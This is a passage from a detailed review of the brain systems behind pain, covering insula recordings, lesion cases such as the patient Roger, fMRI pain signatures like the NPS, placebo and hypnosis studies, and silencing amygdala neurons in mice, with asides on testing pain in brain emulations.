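Temperature remains a possible explanation. In anaesthetised monkeys, neurons in this part of the insula respond to both harmless and harmful temperatures. If some human neurons there respond to warmth, cooling the skin would have reduced their activity whether or not it relieved the pain. Segerdahl and colleagues considered using harmless warmth as the control, but volunteers soon stopped noticing it. They accept that the area may process temperature too, and they agree with their critics that no single region produces pain. Blood flow also changed in many other regions between rest and the worst pain, though it didn't follow the pain ratings throughout.

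### Recording from inside the insula

Liberati and colleagues recorded directly from 47 sites in the insulae of six patients, who received laser pulses, vibrations, tones and flashes of light. The patients rated all four as equally intense, but only the laser hurt. Each kind of stimulus came in a separate block, so patients had no reason to expect pain during the blocks without the laser.

All four kinds of stimuli produced large waves at the same sites, in both the front and the back of the insula. The researchers then separated the waves statistically into components with different sources. Components common to all four kinds of stimuli explained 88% of the first peak of the laser response and 95% of the second. A small component responded to both the laser and the vibration, but no component responded only to the laser.

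These recordings support the conclusion from the scans that the large response to a sudden burn is not a sign of pain. But Mouraux and Iannetti note that it could conceal a smaller response that is specific to pain. Liberati and colleagues also filtered out activity faster than 40 cycles a second, which would have removed most of the gamma band. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* reports that gamma activity in the insula increases during painful heat but not during harmless heat.

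But painful heat is also harder to ignore than harmless heat, and fast activity in this area can occur without pain. Parvizi and colleagues found that activity above 70 cycles a second increased in the dorsal posterior region when patients clicked a mouse, in much the same places where stimulation caused feelings in the hand. The brain scans in *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, however, showed no increase there during finger movements or breathlessness. A scan could miss such brief activity and make the area look more selective for pain than it is.

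The best evidence for a selective response comes from Horing, Sprenger and Büchel (2019), in *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience*. They scanned 26 people during heat and loud beeps, each at six strengths. Three of the heat strengths were painful, and three of the beep strengths were unpleasant. The researchers matched heat and sound using skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rather than ratings, and selected participants in whom the two had similar effects.

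An area had to meet four conditions to count as preferring pain. It had to respond more to painful heat than to harmless heat, and more to painful heat than to unpleasant sound. Its response also had to rise more steeply with people's ratings of painful heat than with their ratings of harmless heat or unpleasant sound. The comparisons with harmless heat should rule out areas that registered only temperature, and the comparisons with sound should rule out areas that registered only salience.

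One area at the rear of the parietal operculum met all four conditions. The dorsal posterior insula did not, although it responded more to heat than to sound. Sweating is an imperfect measure of salience, and the study did not include strong but painless touch, so the opercular area might also respond to other intense sensations on the skin. Its peak was about 16 millimetres further from the middle of the brain than the peak in the dorsal posterior insula, and Mazzola and colleagues produced no pain by stimulating the outer part of S2. The area that responds most selectively to pain may therefore not be where stimulation causes it, which complicates the idea of a single pain centre.

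Garcia-Larrea (2012), in *The posterior insular-opercular region and the search of a primary cortex for pain*, proposes that the region is the main receiving area for the whole spinothalamic system, which carries temperature, some kinds of gentle touch and signals from the internal organs as well as nociception. This interpretation fits most of these results. Pain would then be one product of a system that monitors the body. Silencing the region would also remove several other sensations, and would stop pain only if pain could not arise in another way.

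### Pain after damage

Strokes show that pain can arise in other ways. In 2010 Garcia-Larrea and colleagues described five patients with damage to the posterior insula and inner operculum. Their sensitivity to pain and temperature was severely impaired, but they could still recognise objects by touch and sense the position of their joints. The same damage had left all five with central pain, which comes from damage to the brain or spinal cord itself and can occur without a painful stimulus.

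This resembles the burning in a numb area that can follow a cordotomy, and neurons that have lost their usual input may be responsible here too. Because all five patients had pain, their cases can't show how often such strokes cause it. Surgery provides a little more evidence. Of three people who had the posterior operculo-insular cortex removed to treat epilepsy, two developed central pain and lost their sense of temperature on the opposite side of the body.

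In other patients, damage has had much less effect on the ability to feel pain. Liberati and colleagues cite a study that found no measurable change in pain thresholds in 24 people with strokes involving the insula. Greenspan and colleagues had people with damage to the posterior insula keep a hand in very cold water. The hand began to hurt at the usual point, but they could tolerate the pain for longer. However, *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* lists other studies in which pain thresholds rose after damage to one insula.

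Damage can even make pain stronger. Starr, Sawaki and colleagues (2009), in *Roles of the insular cortex in the modulation of pain*, tested two people with extensive damage to the insula. Both rated painful stimuli as considerably more intense than healthy people of the same age did, and S1 on the damaged side responded much more strongly than normal. The researchers suggest that the insula normally helps other areas use earlier knowledge, and conclude that the brain can produce pain without it. These two cases show that large insular lesions need not abolish pain, but they are too few to show that such lesions usually increase it.

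The patient known as Roger still felt pain after extensive damage to the insula on both sides, which the pain centre theory can't easily explain. When only one insula is damaged, the other could still act as a pain centre, since Liberati and colleagues found that a laser pulse on either hand produced responses of similar size in the same insula. Davis and colleagues also cite cases in which people could feel pain after losing the entire hemisphere opposite the painful side.

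One patient had seizures that began with a scream and an intense burning over the left half of the body. Isnard and colleagues traced them to a small malformation at the back of the right insula, and the seizures stopped after doctors destroyed it with heat. Just before each seizure, fast activity appeared in the posterior insula, the operculum and the mid-cingulate cortex, but in none of the 14 other regions with electrodes. The treatment removed the trigger for the seizures, which doesn't show that the patient would no longer have felt pain from other causes, such as a burned hand.

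Researchers can also disrupt the area temporarily, which gives the brain less time to adapt than a stroke does. Lenoir and colleagues applied magnetic pulses over the operculo-insular cortex of 17 people. This impaired their perception of heat signals carried by A-delta fibres, the source of first pain, but not of harmless warmth, cold or vibration. Denis and colleagues stimulated the insula of six patients through implanted electrodes, 150 times a second for ten minutes. Afterwards, the patients' pain threshold was higher for heat but unchanged for pressure.

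So the area seems to contribute to the pain of a burn in a healthy brain, but a larger trial suggests that it may contribute less to chronic pain. Galhardoni and colleagues treated 98 people with central pain, giving some of them magnetic stimulation of the posterior insula and others a sham treatment. The real stimulation raised the temperature at which heat became painful, but it had no significant effect on their chronic pain symptoms or quality of life.

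### Why stimulation can mislead

An electrode also activates areas beyond the site it stimulates, because electrical pulses travel in both directions along nerve fibres, including fibres that merely pass by the electrode. Parvizi and colleagues acknowledge that a sensation may therefore come from distant areas and not from the site they stimulated. The effects can reach the brainstem. In mice, activating the fibres that run from the posterior insula to the dorsal raphe, a group of brainstem cells, kept the animals oversensitive to pain even without any injury signal.

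Stimulation therefore shows that activity starting in the posterior insula can cause pain in an otherwise working brain. It does not show where the pain is finally produced or whether it depends on that area. A region that causes no pain when stimulated may still be involved in pain, because a burst of identical pulses may not resemble the region's normal activity. The front of the insula, for example, produced no sensation under stimulation even though it was active during a task. The cingulate cortex might likewise contribute to pain even if stimulating it causes none.

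In an emulation, researchers could stimulate the posterior insula while blocking its outgoing connections one at a time. If the emulation stopped reporting pain when they blocked the signals to a particular region, that region would probably be involved in producing the pain or reporting it. To test whether pain depends on the posterior insula, they would have to silence it and burn the simulated hand. They would also have to keep the posterior insula silent for some time to see whether central pain developed.

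## Brain-wide patterns that predict pain

The posterior insula and its neighbours respond to warmth and touch as well as pain, so activity in any one of these areas is an unreliable sign of pain. A combination of areas may be more informative. Researchers have trained statistical models, called pain signatures, to predict people's pain ratings from scans of much of the brain. Each signature is a set of weights that specifies how much activity at each location raises or lowers the predicted pain. The best signatures are good at detecting a painful burn in a healthy volunteer. But a signature can predict pain without identifying the activity that causes it, and switching pain off requires knowing the cause.

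### How to build a signature

In *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain* (2013), Wager, Atlas and colleagues built the best-known example, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), from scans of 20 people. They heated a patch of each person's left forearm to one of four temperatures, one harmlessly warm and three painful, and asked for a rating each time. Averaging each person's scans at each temperature gave them 80 maps of brain activity, each with a matching pain rating.

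Wager and colleagues used only the voxels (the small blocks that make up a scan) in regions that earlier studies had linked to pain, but this still left thousands. Their model gives every voxel a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight 1 × activity 1) + (weight 2 × activity 2) + …

With thousands of weights and only 80 maps, many sets of weights would fit the ratings perfectly by chance but fail to predict a new person's ratings. The researchers therefore condensed the voxels into fewer patterns, each capturing voxels that tend to rise and fall together, and dropped the less useful patterns. To test the model, they fitted it to 19 people, predicted the ratings of the twentieth, and repeated this with each person left out once. On average, the predictions were wrong by about one point on a nine-point scale.

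A signature can distinguish scans that look the same on average. Suppose it covers only three locations, with weights of 2, 1 and −1:

| | Activity at A (weight 2) | Activity at B (weight 1) | Activity at C (weight −1) | Average activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 |
| Second scan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 |

The average activity is 2 in both scans, but the predicted pain is much higher for the first because its activity is concentrated where the weight is highest. More activity at C lowers the predicted pain because the weight there is negative.

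### How well the NPS detects pain

In the first 20 people, the NPS distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth, from waiting for pain and from remembering it. In each comparison, it correctly classified at least 94% of both the painful and the painless conditions. Wager and colleagues then applied the same weights to 33 new people in a different scanner. They had to adjust the cut-off between pain and no pain, but the NPS correctly classified 93% of both the painful and the painless conditions.

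In this second group, the score correlated slightly more strongly with people's pain ratings (0.73) than with the temperature (0.65). It also predicted the ratings when the researchers controlled for temperature, so it reflected more than temperature alone. However, it was higher for strong painless warmth than for mild warmth, which suggests that it partly reflects the strength of any sensation on the skin.

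The third study tested social rejection, which some researchers believe shares brain mechanisms with physical pain. Forty people who had recently been through a painful break-up looked at photographs of their former partner and of a friend. The former partner's photograph increased activity in several regions that also respond to burns, including the anterior insula and S2. Yet the NPS response did not distinguish the two photographs better than chance, and it was much stronger for painful heat than for either photograph. Pain and rejection seem to differ in the pattern of activity within these regions, since the researchers could still separate the two using the NPS weights from one region at a time.

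In the fourth study, 21 people received the opioid remifentanil during painful heat. The NPS score fell by 53% at the highest concentration. It fell just as much when the researchers had told participants they were not receiving any drug.

The NPS is most accurate when researchers compare two scans of the same person and label the higher-scoring one as painful. This method identified the painful condition every time in the main comparisons of the first two studies, and 95% of the time when the alternative was rejection. A fixed cut-off needs only one scan, but in the third study it detected 85% of the painful conditions and wrongly classified 27% of the rejection conditions as painful. With that many false alarms, most positive results would be wrong in a group where few people were in pain.

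The NPS also works for some kinds of pain other than burns. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* (2020) found that it responded to pain in the internal organs as well as in the outer body. Brain activity during pain matched the NPS about four times as strongly as it matched a signature for social rejection, and twelve times as strongly as it matched one for negative emotion. The match with the NPS was still weak, with an average correlation of 0.074, but it was very consistent across people.

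### Pain that changes without the score

The NPS seems to miss part of what makes a burn hurt. In *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation on Pain*, Woo, Roy and colleagues (2015) asked 33 people to change their pain from heat by imagination. Participants rated the pain higher when they pictured their skin sizzling against glowing metal, and lower when they thought of the heat as a blanket on a cold day. The NPS score rose steeply with temperature, but Woo and colleagues found no difference in it between the two kinds of imagining.

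The change in ratings correlated with activity in a different pathway, between the nucleus accumbens, a deep structure involved in motivation and reward, and the lower inner part of the prefrontal cortex. The nucleus accumbens became more active when people tried to reduce their pain. Higher activity there correlated with higher activity in the prefrontal area, which in turn correlated with lower pain ratings. The nucleus accumbens did not respond to the temperature of the stimulus.

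It is unclear whether the imagining changed the pain or only the ratings. The instructions made it obvious which way the ratings were supposed to go, and some participants may have adjusted theirs to match. Woo and colleagues reply that it would be premature to dismiss the pathway as merely a source of bias, because other studies have found that the connection between these two areas predicts who will develop chronic back pain. This is a good reason to think that the pathway matters for pain, but it doesn't show that the pathway changed anyone's pain in this experiment. The NPS misses part of what makes pain hurt if the pain did change, but it was more accurate than the ratings if only the ratings changed.

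Placebos raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, Botvinik-Nezer, Petre and colleagues (2024) rubbed the same inactive cream on two areas of skin in 392 people and told them that the cream on one area was a painkiller. They reinforced the belief by secretly using weaker heat on that area during training. In the scanner, the heat was the same on both areas, but people rated their pain 0.53 standard deviations lower on the "treated" skin. The NPS score fell by only 0.04 standard deviations, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect by 23 to 1. The cream also reduced ratings of painful pressure, which hadn't been part of the training, and the NPS score didn't fall.

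An earlier analysis of 603 people from 20 studies had found that placebos produced a small but real reduction in the NPS, of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.66 for pain ratings. *Meta-analysis of neural systems underlying placebo analgesia from individual participant fMRI data* (2021) examined the same data region by region and found that placebos reduced activity in parts of the insula and thalamus, both of which contribute to the NPS. A signature's score can therefore stay almost the same while activity changes in some of the regions it covers.

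The type of placebo may matter too. In *Meta-analytic evidence for distinct neural correlates of conditioned versus verbally induced placebo*, Spisak, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 409 people in 16 studies. In some studies the researchers only told people that a treatment worked, while in others they also trained them with secretly weakened stimuli. People who felt more relief tended to have lower NPS activity, and this link was stronger in the studies with training. Spisak and colleagues also point out that the evidence that placebos release the body's own opioids or weaken responses in the spinal cord comes only from studies with training.

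Training may therefore cause some people's nervous systems to reduce the injury signal itself. But the studies with and without training could have differed in other ways, and the experiment with 392 people used training and found no average fall in the NPS. At least in these experiments, most placebo relief seems to come from something the NPS doesn't measure.

### A score that rises without pain

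The NPS score can also rise when nothing hurts. In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, 40 people breathed through a device that made it hard to inhale, waited for this to happen, and at other times tapped their thumb against their fingers. All three raised the score, finger tapping the most. The results for breathlessness and waiting were repeated in a second group of 19 people.

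This experiment included no painful stimuli, so it can't show whether finger tapping raises the score as much as a burn does. It does show that a score above zero isn't enough to conclude that someone is in pain. Anyone using the score to detect pain would need a cut-off based on scores for painful and painless stimuli, measured in the same scanner and preferably in the same person. The finding also fits the idea that much of the brain's response to a burn involves noticing it and preparing to act.

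### Signatures for other aspects of pain

Researchers have since trained signatures to predict other things about pain, several of which Picard, Kunz and colleagues (2024), in *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain*, describe and compare:

| Signature | What researchers trained it to predict |
|---|---|
| Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) | Ratings of pain as heat becomes stronger |
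| Stimulus intensity independent pain signature (SIIPS) | Differences in pain ratings that remain after removing the effects of heat and the NPS |
| Thermal pain aversive signature | Negative feelings during painful heat |
| Pain value pattern | The value people place on future pain when weighing it against money |
| Facial expression of pain signature | How strongly pain shows on the face |

The SIIPS captures some of what the NPS misses. In the study of 392 people, the placebo cream lowered the SIIPS score during both heat and pressure but did not change the NPS score.

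Picard and colleagues created the last signature in the table because none of the other four could predict facial expressions. They gave healthy volunteers moderately painful heat and scored their facial movements. The four existing signatures correlated with these scores at only 0.02 to 0.07, while the new one reached 0.54. A model based only on the motor cortex did significantly worse, so the new signature wasn't simply detecting the commands that move the face. However, they had no scans of people faking pain or showing other emotions, so the signature might respond to those as well.

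The new pattern for facial expressions had very little in common with the older patterns for pain ratings. This complicates the search for a single pain pattern, because expressions and ratings are both signs of the same burn. It also means that an emulation could stop grimacing while the activity that predicts its pain ratings remained unchanged.

Long-lasting pain is even harder to predict. Wager and colleagues developed the NPS using seconds-long heat on healthy people, and warned that it had not been validated for clinical pain. Woo and colleagues note that spontaneous chronic pain is more closely related to activity in the lower inner prefrontal cortex than to activity in the NPS regions. A patient might therefore be in constant pain without a high NPS score.

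Recent work on chronic pain has looked at connectivity, the tendency of activity in different brain regions to rise and fall together. In *Predicting pain location from resting-state brain fMRI*, Cummings, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 275 resting patients with chronic low back pain and had them draw where they felt pain, numbness or pins and needles. They found groups of symptoms that went with distinct patterns of connectivity, and some of these groups resembled known types of pain. These findings may eventually help doctors choose treatments, but a model that relates brain activity to where symptoms occur isn't designed to track whether a patient's pain has stopped.

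### How widely the brain carries information about pain

The NPS covers many regions, but a single region might have predicted pain equally well. Petre and colleagues tested this with scans of 376 people from 11 studies. They divided the brain into 486 regions and trained a separate model for each region, for larger networks, for two sets of regions spanning several brain systems, and for the whole brain. They compared the models in seven of the studies and kept the other four to check the results.

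Fifty-one regions could each predict pain on their own, including the posterior insula, parts of the thalamus and the ACC, the periaqueductal grey, and areas of the cerebellum. None was clearly the best. A small area in the right ACC predicted pain best when the researchers used all seven studies, but the best region changed when they used different subsets of the data. This may help to explain why research groups have argued for different pain centres.

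The models that spanned several systems predicted pain about 20% more accurately than models based on any single region or network. They covered roughly 30% of the brain, and adding the other 70% did not improve their predictions. They were also better at distinguishing pain from other demanding or unpleasant experiences, such as hearing distressing sounds or holding something in memory.

But a single region accounted for 81% as much of the variation in pain as the whole-brain model. In the four studies held back for testing, the existing whole-brain model predicted pain no better than the existing single-region model, although it did better when the researchers retrained both on the new data. So information about pain is widely distributed, but much of it is repeated across regions.

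Models that use more of the brain predict pain better, but this is weaker evidence for distributed pain than it first appears. Scans are noisy, so combining ten regions would improve the prediction even if they all carried the same information with different noise. Petre and colleagues argue that the regions contribute unique signals. Some of them probably do, since the whole-brain model picked up part of the effects of both temperature and expectation, which may well act on different areas. But if one region produced the pain and sent the result to 50 others, all 51 could predict it.

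The comparison conditions matter as much as the number of regions. Most of the evidence for the NPS comes from comparing painful heat with warmth, which is less intense, or with pictures, which don't involve the body. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2019) compared painful laser pulses with painless electrical pulses to the same leg, matched for how strong or noticeable they felt. It used two datasets, one from 51 people in China and one from the 14 volunteers in whom Mouraux and colleagues had earlier found no response unique to pain.

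Liang and colleagues removed differences in the overall level of activity, so that a model could use only the pattern of activity across the pain matrix. A model trained on the Chinese data correctly identified 80% of the scans in the smaller dataset as pain or touch. A model trained on the smaller dataset identified 69% of the Chinese scans, where guessing would give 50%. The pattern therefore helps distinguish pain from an equally noticeable touch, even though the same regions respond to both.

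No single region could do this across the two datasets. That is consistent with the finding that 51 regions each predict pain on their own, because the tasks were different. A region that responds to the strength of any sensation can predict which of two burns hurts more, but it can't tell a burn from an equally strong tap.

However, the laser pulses were also hot, unlike the electrical ones, and they were the only stimuli that activated the spinothalamic system. The model might have learned to detect heat or spinothalamic signals, whether or not they were painful. Comparing painful heat with equally noticeable painless heat would test whether the model detects pain itself, but it is hard to make heat that noticeable without making it painful.

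### Why a signature is not a switch

The visual network was one of the networks that predicted pain in the study by Petre and colleagues. Blind people feel pain, so destroying the visual cortex would be a poor way to relieve it. Activity there may have differed because people in pain looked at the screen differently, or because pain changes how alert they are. A model that only has to predict pain ratings can use such activity just as well as activity that causes the pain.

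A location can have a large weight without carrying any information about pain. Suppose activity at one location equals pain plus a disturbance caused by breathing, and activity at a second location equals the disturbance alone. The best prediction of pain is the first minus the second, so the weights are 1 and −1. If the pain is 5 and the disturbance is 3, the activity is 8 and 3, and the predicted pain is 5. Silencing the second location would raise the prediction to 8 without changing the pain.

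Small weights can mislead in the opposite way. If two locations carry the same information, a model may use only one of them and give the other a weight near zero, even if the pain depends on it. Zhang and colleagues' model of pain sensitivity barely got worse when they left out any one region, which shows how much the information in different regions can overlap.

The weights also depend on what the model is trained to predict. The signature for facial expressions has negative weights in the mid-cingulate cortex, perhaps because this region helps people suppress a grimace, while the NPS has positive weights in the nearby upper part of the ACC. The NPS also has negative weights in several areas towards the back of the brain and in the lower inner prefrontal cortex. Liang and colleagues found very few consistently negative weights when they compared pain with touch, sound and light, and suggest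 that the NPS's negative weights may depend on the data and method.

For these reasons, forcing the score to zero would not necessarily remove the pain. In the example with three locations, the first scan had activity of 3 at A, 2 at B and 1 at C, and a score of 7. Raising the activity at C from 1 to 8 would bring the score to zero without changing A or B. If the pain came from A, the person would still feel the same amount of pain.

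Silencing every location with a positive weight might well stop the pain, but it would be much like silencing the pain matrix, since these locations include parts of the thalamus, S2, the insula and the ACC.

### Using signatures to monitor an intervention

A signature could be useful for detecting pain even though it doesn't control it. Wager and colleagues suggest that signatures might one day help to confirm pain in patients who can't communicate, but warn that a signature couldn't rule out pain that arises in an unusual way. A high score would therefore be a reason to look for pain and treat it, while a low score would be much weaker evidence that there was none.

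This would be particularly helpful with an emulation that had stopped complaining after a virtual lesion. Researchers could train a signature on the emulation's own activity while it could still report pain. They could include different kinds of pain, along with breathlessness, movement and loud noises, so that the signature would be less likely to mistake those other experiences for pain. If the emulation stopped reporting pain after the lesion but the signature's score still rose whenever the simulated hand was pinched, researchers would have good reason to suspect that the emulation still felt pain and could no longer report it.

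A fall in the score would be harder to interpret, because silencing neurons with positive weights would lower the score automatically, whether or not the pain changed. Researchers would need a second signature based only on neurons outside the lesion. Even that signature could fail if those neurons had depended on the silenced ones for information about pain, or if the lesion had changed how they work.

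The researchers would also have to avoid choosing the lesion by its effect on the score. If they tried thousands of lesions and kept the one that lowered the score most, they might find one that lowers the score without reducing pain. They could reduce this risk by reserving some signatures, such as one for facial expressions, for checking the result.

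## Separating the intensity of pain from its unpleasantness

Pain signatures mostly predict how strong a pain is, but the reason to switch pain off is how bad it feels. If a separate circuit produced the unpleasantness, it would be a better target than everything else that responds to a burn. An emulation without that circuit might still notice that its simulated hand was burning, and be able to say where the pain was and how strong, but not mind it. The best-known candidate is the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), and a more recent one is a group of neurons in the amygdala. People who have lost these regions don't reliably stop minding pain, but mice behave as though they mind it less when researchers silence selected neurons there.

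### Two ratings of one pain

Researchers measure the intensity and unpleasantness of pain by asking people to rate each separately. The standard instructions, which Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues reproduce in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, compare pain to the sound of a radio. As the volume goes up, the listener can report how loud the sound is, which corresponds to the pain's intensity, or how much it bothers them, which corresponds to its unpleasantness.

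People usually rate more intense pain as more unpleasant, just as loud music usually bothers them more than quiet music. *Pain and the emotional brain* points out that this makes it hard to find brain activity related to unpleasantness alone. But the ratings of intensity and unpleasantness can diverge, and people tend to find pain connected with illness more unpleasant. Hofbauer (2002), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Pain Perception and Its Alteration by Conscious State*, gives the example of a heart attack and heartburn, which may feel alike in strength and quality but affect people very differently.

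The IASP defines pain as unpleasant. By that definition, an emulation that had lost only the unpleasantness would no longer be in pain, even if it could still rate how strong a burning sensation was.

### Changing the ratings with hypnosis

In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex*, Rainville and colleagues (1997) hypnotised volunteers and suggested that painful heat would feel more or less unpleasant, while keeping the heat itself the same. This changed the volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness but not of intensity. Positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow, showed that the response to the heat also changed in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) but not in the primary somatosensory cortex (S1).

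Hypnosis alone doesn't seem to explain the result. According to *Neuroscientific results of experimental studies on the control of acute pain*, the volunteers also had scans while alert and while hypnotised without any suggestion about pain. In both conditions, painful heat activated S1, S2, the insula and the ACC.

Some of the same researchers then tried to change intensity instead. In *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* (2001), Hofbauer, Rainville and colleagues suggested to ten hypnotised volunteers that the heat would feel more or less intense. This time, activity changed significantly in S1 but not in the ACC. The researchers called the two results a double dissociation, because each region had changed with one aspect of pain and not the other, and concluded that the regions are relatively specialised.

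The fuller account in Hofbauer's thesis makes the dissociation look less clear. The volunteers were chosen from a group of 22 because they could reliably change their pain, and they held one hand for a minute in water at 46 to 47.5 °C. The suggestions concerned only intensity, but the unpleasantness ratings changed as well. The two ratings correlated at 0.81, so either one accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the other. If activity in the ACC follows unpleasantness, it should have changed in this experiment too.

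Activity in the ACC may also have changed with the intensity of pain. When Hofbauer and colleagues compared the suggestions for more and less intense pain, the test statistic was 2.91 in S1 and 1.43 in the ACC, and the threshold for significance was 2.5. With ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a real but smaller change in the ACC. If the ACC did change, the two experiments separate it from S1 less clearly. Two parts of the insula also changed significantly. One was more active when the suggestions made the pain stronger, and the other was less active.

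In other experiments, the regions have changed together. *Brain Responses to Hypnotic Verbal Suggestions Predict Pain Modulation* reports that when suggestions made electric shocks more or less painful, responses in the thalamus and in the somatosensory, insular and cingulate cortex all changed in the same direction.

The ACC may have some particular connection with unpleasantness, though scans can't show whether unpleasantness depends on it. Its activity changed in the first hypnosis experiment, which could be because a pain that seems more unpleasant may also attract more attention. But a pain that seems stronger should attract more attention too, and ACC activity did not change significantly in the second experiment, which altered how strong the pain seemed.

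### Operations on the cingulate cortex and frontal lobes

In the early 1950s, doctors described patients who seemed indifferent to pain after large lesions that included the ACC on both sides. These patients also had akinetic mutism, a state in which someone is awake but hardly moves or speaks, so they may have minded pain without reacting to it. Surgeons soon began making smaller lesions in the ACC, an operation called cingulotomy, to treat chronic pain that nothing else had relieved.

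After the operation, most patients still felt their pain but were less anxious and distressed about it, as one would expect if the ACC produced the unpleasantness. Feinstein and colleagues object that most of these studies were poorly controlled and that the surgeons did not test sensation quantitatively. The main measure of success was whether patients had opiate withdrawal symptoms, which is a poor guide to how unpleasant a pain feels.

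In a 2001 study of cingulotomy by R. A. Cohen and colleagues, most patients reported mild improvement after a year and dwelt on their pain less, but most still had significant pain. The operation might therefore have changed how patients thought about their pain more than how the pain felt. Dwelling on pain less is still a benefit, and it may well reduce suffering even if each moment of pain is as unpleasant as before.

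Feinstein and colleagues found only two reports in which researchers had tested a patient's response to painful heat or cold after cingulotomy. In both, the patient rated the pain as more intense and more unpleasant than before surgery. One of these patients had schizoaffective disorder and had also had a capsulotomy, which cuts fibres connecting the frontal lobes with deeper brain structures, so it is unclear which operation raised that patient's ratings, or whether the illness contributed.

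Capsulotomy alone had a different effect on a 22-year-old man who had it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Five days after the operation, he rated heat as both less intense and less unpleasant than before, so the operation hadn't separated the two. He also described very cold water as less painful, yet he took his hand out of it much sooner. Six months later, after the swelling had gone and the lesions had shrunk, his ratings had mostly returned to their level before the operation.

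The evidence for treating pain with cingulotomy is thin, and insurance coverage can reflect this. Under its policy *Stereotactic Cingulotomy and Capsulotomy*, the American health insurer Aetna covers the surgery as a last resort for people with terminal cancer pain, but considers it unproven for chronic pain from other causes.

### Pain asymbolia

People with pain asymbolia can feel pain but don't become distressed or pull away. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula could cause this by disconnecting S2 from the limbic system. Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988, each tested soon after a stroke that damaged the insula on one side.

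In many of these patients, the damage extended into the operculum, S2 and nearby parietal cortex, so damage to the insula may not have caused the condition. Feinstein and colleagues also report that nobody had replicated the finding. The condition suggests that a person can feel pain without minding it, but it doesn't show which tissue a surgeon would have to remove.

The opposite pattern may also exist. *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2019) states that impairing the somatosensory cortex can make it harder to locate a painful stimulus and describe its strength, without reducing the urge to avoid it.

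### Roger

Roger had lost the insula, ACC and amygdala on both sides of his brain, but he still found it very unpleasant to put a hand in ice water. This is evidence against the idea that these three regions together produce the unpleasantness of pain.

When Roger was 28, a herpes infection of the brain destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his ACC and all of his amygdala. It also damaged S2 and the neighbouring operculum on the right. He has severe amnesia and can't smell or taste, but his intelligence, language and attention are normal. Feinstein and colleagues tested his response to pain when he was 55.

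On four days, Roger put a hand into circulating water at 0 °C, using each hand twice. Before each cold test, he put the same hand into comfortably warm water. A curtain hid the hand, and nobody told him in advance whether the water would be warm or cold. He used a slider to continuously rate the intensity of his pain in two of the cold tests and its unpleasantness in the other two. Because of his amnesia, the researchers repeated the rating instructions every 30 seconds.

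They asked him to keep his hand in the water as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men who did the same task. His ratings reached the maximum of 10 in three tests and 8.7 in the fourth. The unpleasantness ratings tended to peak sooner than the intensity ratings. His ratings for the warm water stayed at or near zero.

Roger's behaviour matched his ratings. An expert watched silent videos of the tests without knowing the water temperature and saw signs of pain on his face about 36% of the time in the cold tests and never in the warm ones. His heart rate and sweating increased in the cold water, and he shouted repeatedly. He also understood the difference between the two ratings. When an interviewer asked for something painful that didn't bother him, he mentioned pricking his finger to test his blood for diabetes, which hurts but is necessary.

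Feinstein and colleagues conclude that none of the three regions is necessary for suffering from pain. A small piece of Roger's left insula survived, but earlier tests had indicated that it was disconnected from the rest of his brain. According to anecdotal reports, another patient, who had lost the whole insula on both sides, could also feel pain.

They also suggest that these regions normally help to control pain, since Roger's reactions were sometimes excessive, but the evidence for this is weaker. The healthy men were 29 years old on average and came from an earlier study, so they weren't a close match. Roger's frontal lobe damage could also have made him less able to hold back a shout or keep his hand still, whether or not the water hurt him more. The man who had a capsulotomy took his hand out sooner even though he said the water hurt less. Roger's near-maximal ratings do suggest strong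 pain, but one person's ratings are hard to compare with other people's.

Roger is a single case, and the researchers tested him 27 years after his illness. Several other regions linked to pain had survived, including S1 on both sides, S2 on the left, some cortex just above the left ACC, and most of the thalamus and brainstem. The researchers scanned him to see which of these regions were active when he was in pain, but he moved too much for the scans to be usable.

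Other regions may have taken over during those 27 years. Feinstein and colleagues reply that if other regions could take over, the lost ones can't have been necessary. Their argument holds for permanent damage, but the lost regions might still produce the unpleasantness in an undamaged brain, and Roger might have minded pain less in the weeks after his illness, when nobody tested him. Either way, the case is discouraging for anyone hoping to abolish unpleasantness permanently by removing these regions.

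### Silencing selected neurons in mice

An infection destroys whatever it reaches, including any neurons that were suppressing pain. In mice, researchers can silence only the neurons that respond to a chosen stimulus. Corder and colleagues did this in the basolateral amygdala, which helps assign emotional value to events.

The researchers first attached miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and watched the activity of individual neurons while touching a hind paw with hot water, cold liquid or a pin. About 24% of the active neurons responded to these painful stimuli. Many of them also responded to other unpleasant things, such as bitter tastes, loud noises or puffs of air. About 6% of all the neurons they observed responded only to the heat, cold or pin.

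In other mice, the researchers genetically labeled neurons that were active during pinpricks so that a drug could later silence them. With these neurons silenced, the mice still pulled their paws away from a pin as readily as before, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made fewer attempts to escape. On a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, they entered the painful zones more often and stayed there longer. They behaved normally in a test of anxiety and still preferred sugar water to plain water.

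Silencing also worked for pain after nerve damage. A light touch activated few of the pain-responsive neurons before the injury but far more afterwards, and the mice began to react to it as if it hurt. Corder and colleagues labelled and then silenced the neurons that touch now activated. The mice became almost indifferent to whether they stood on a cold floor or a neutral one, although their reflexes remained oversensitive.

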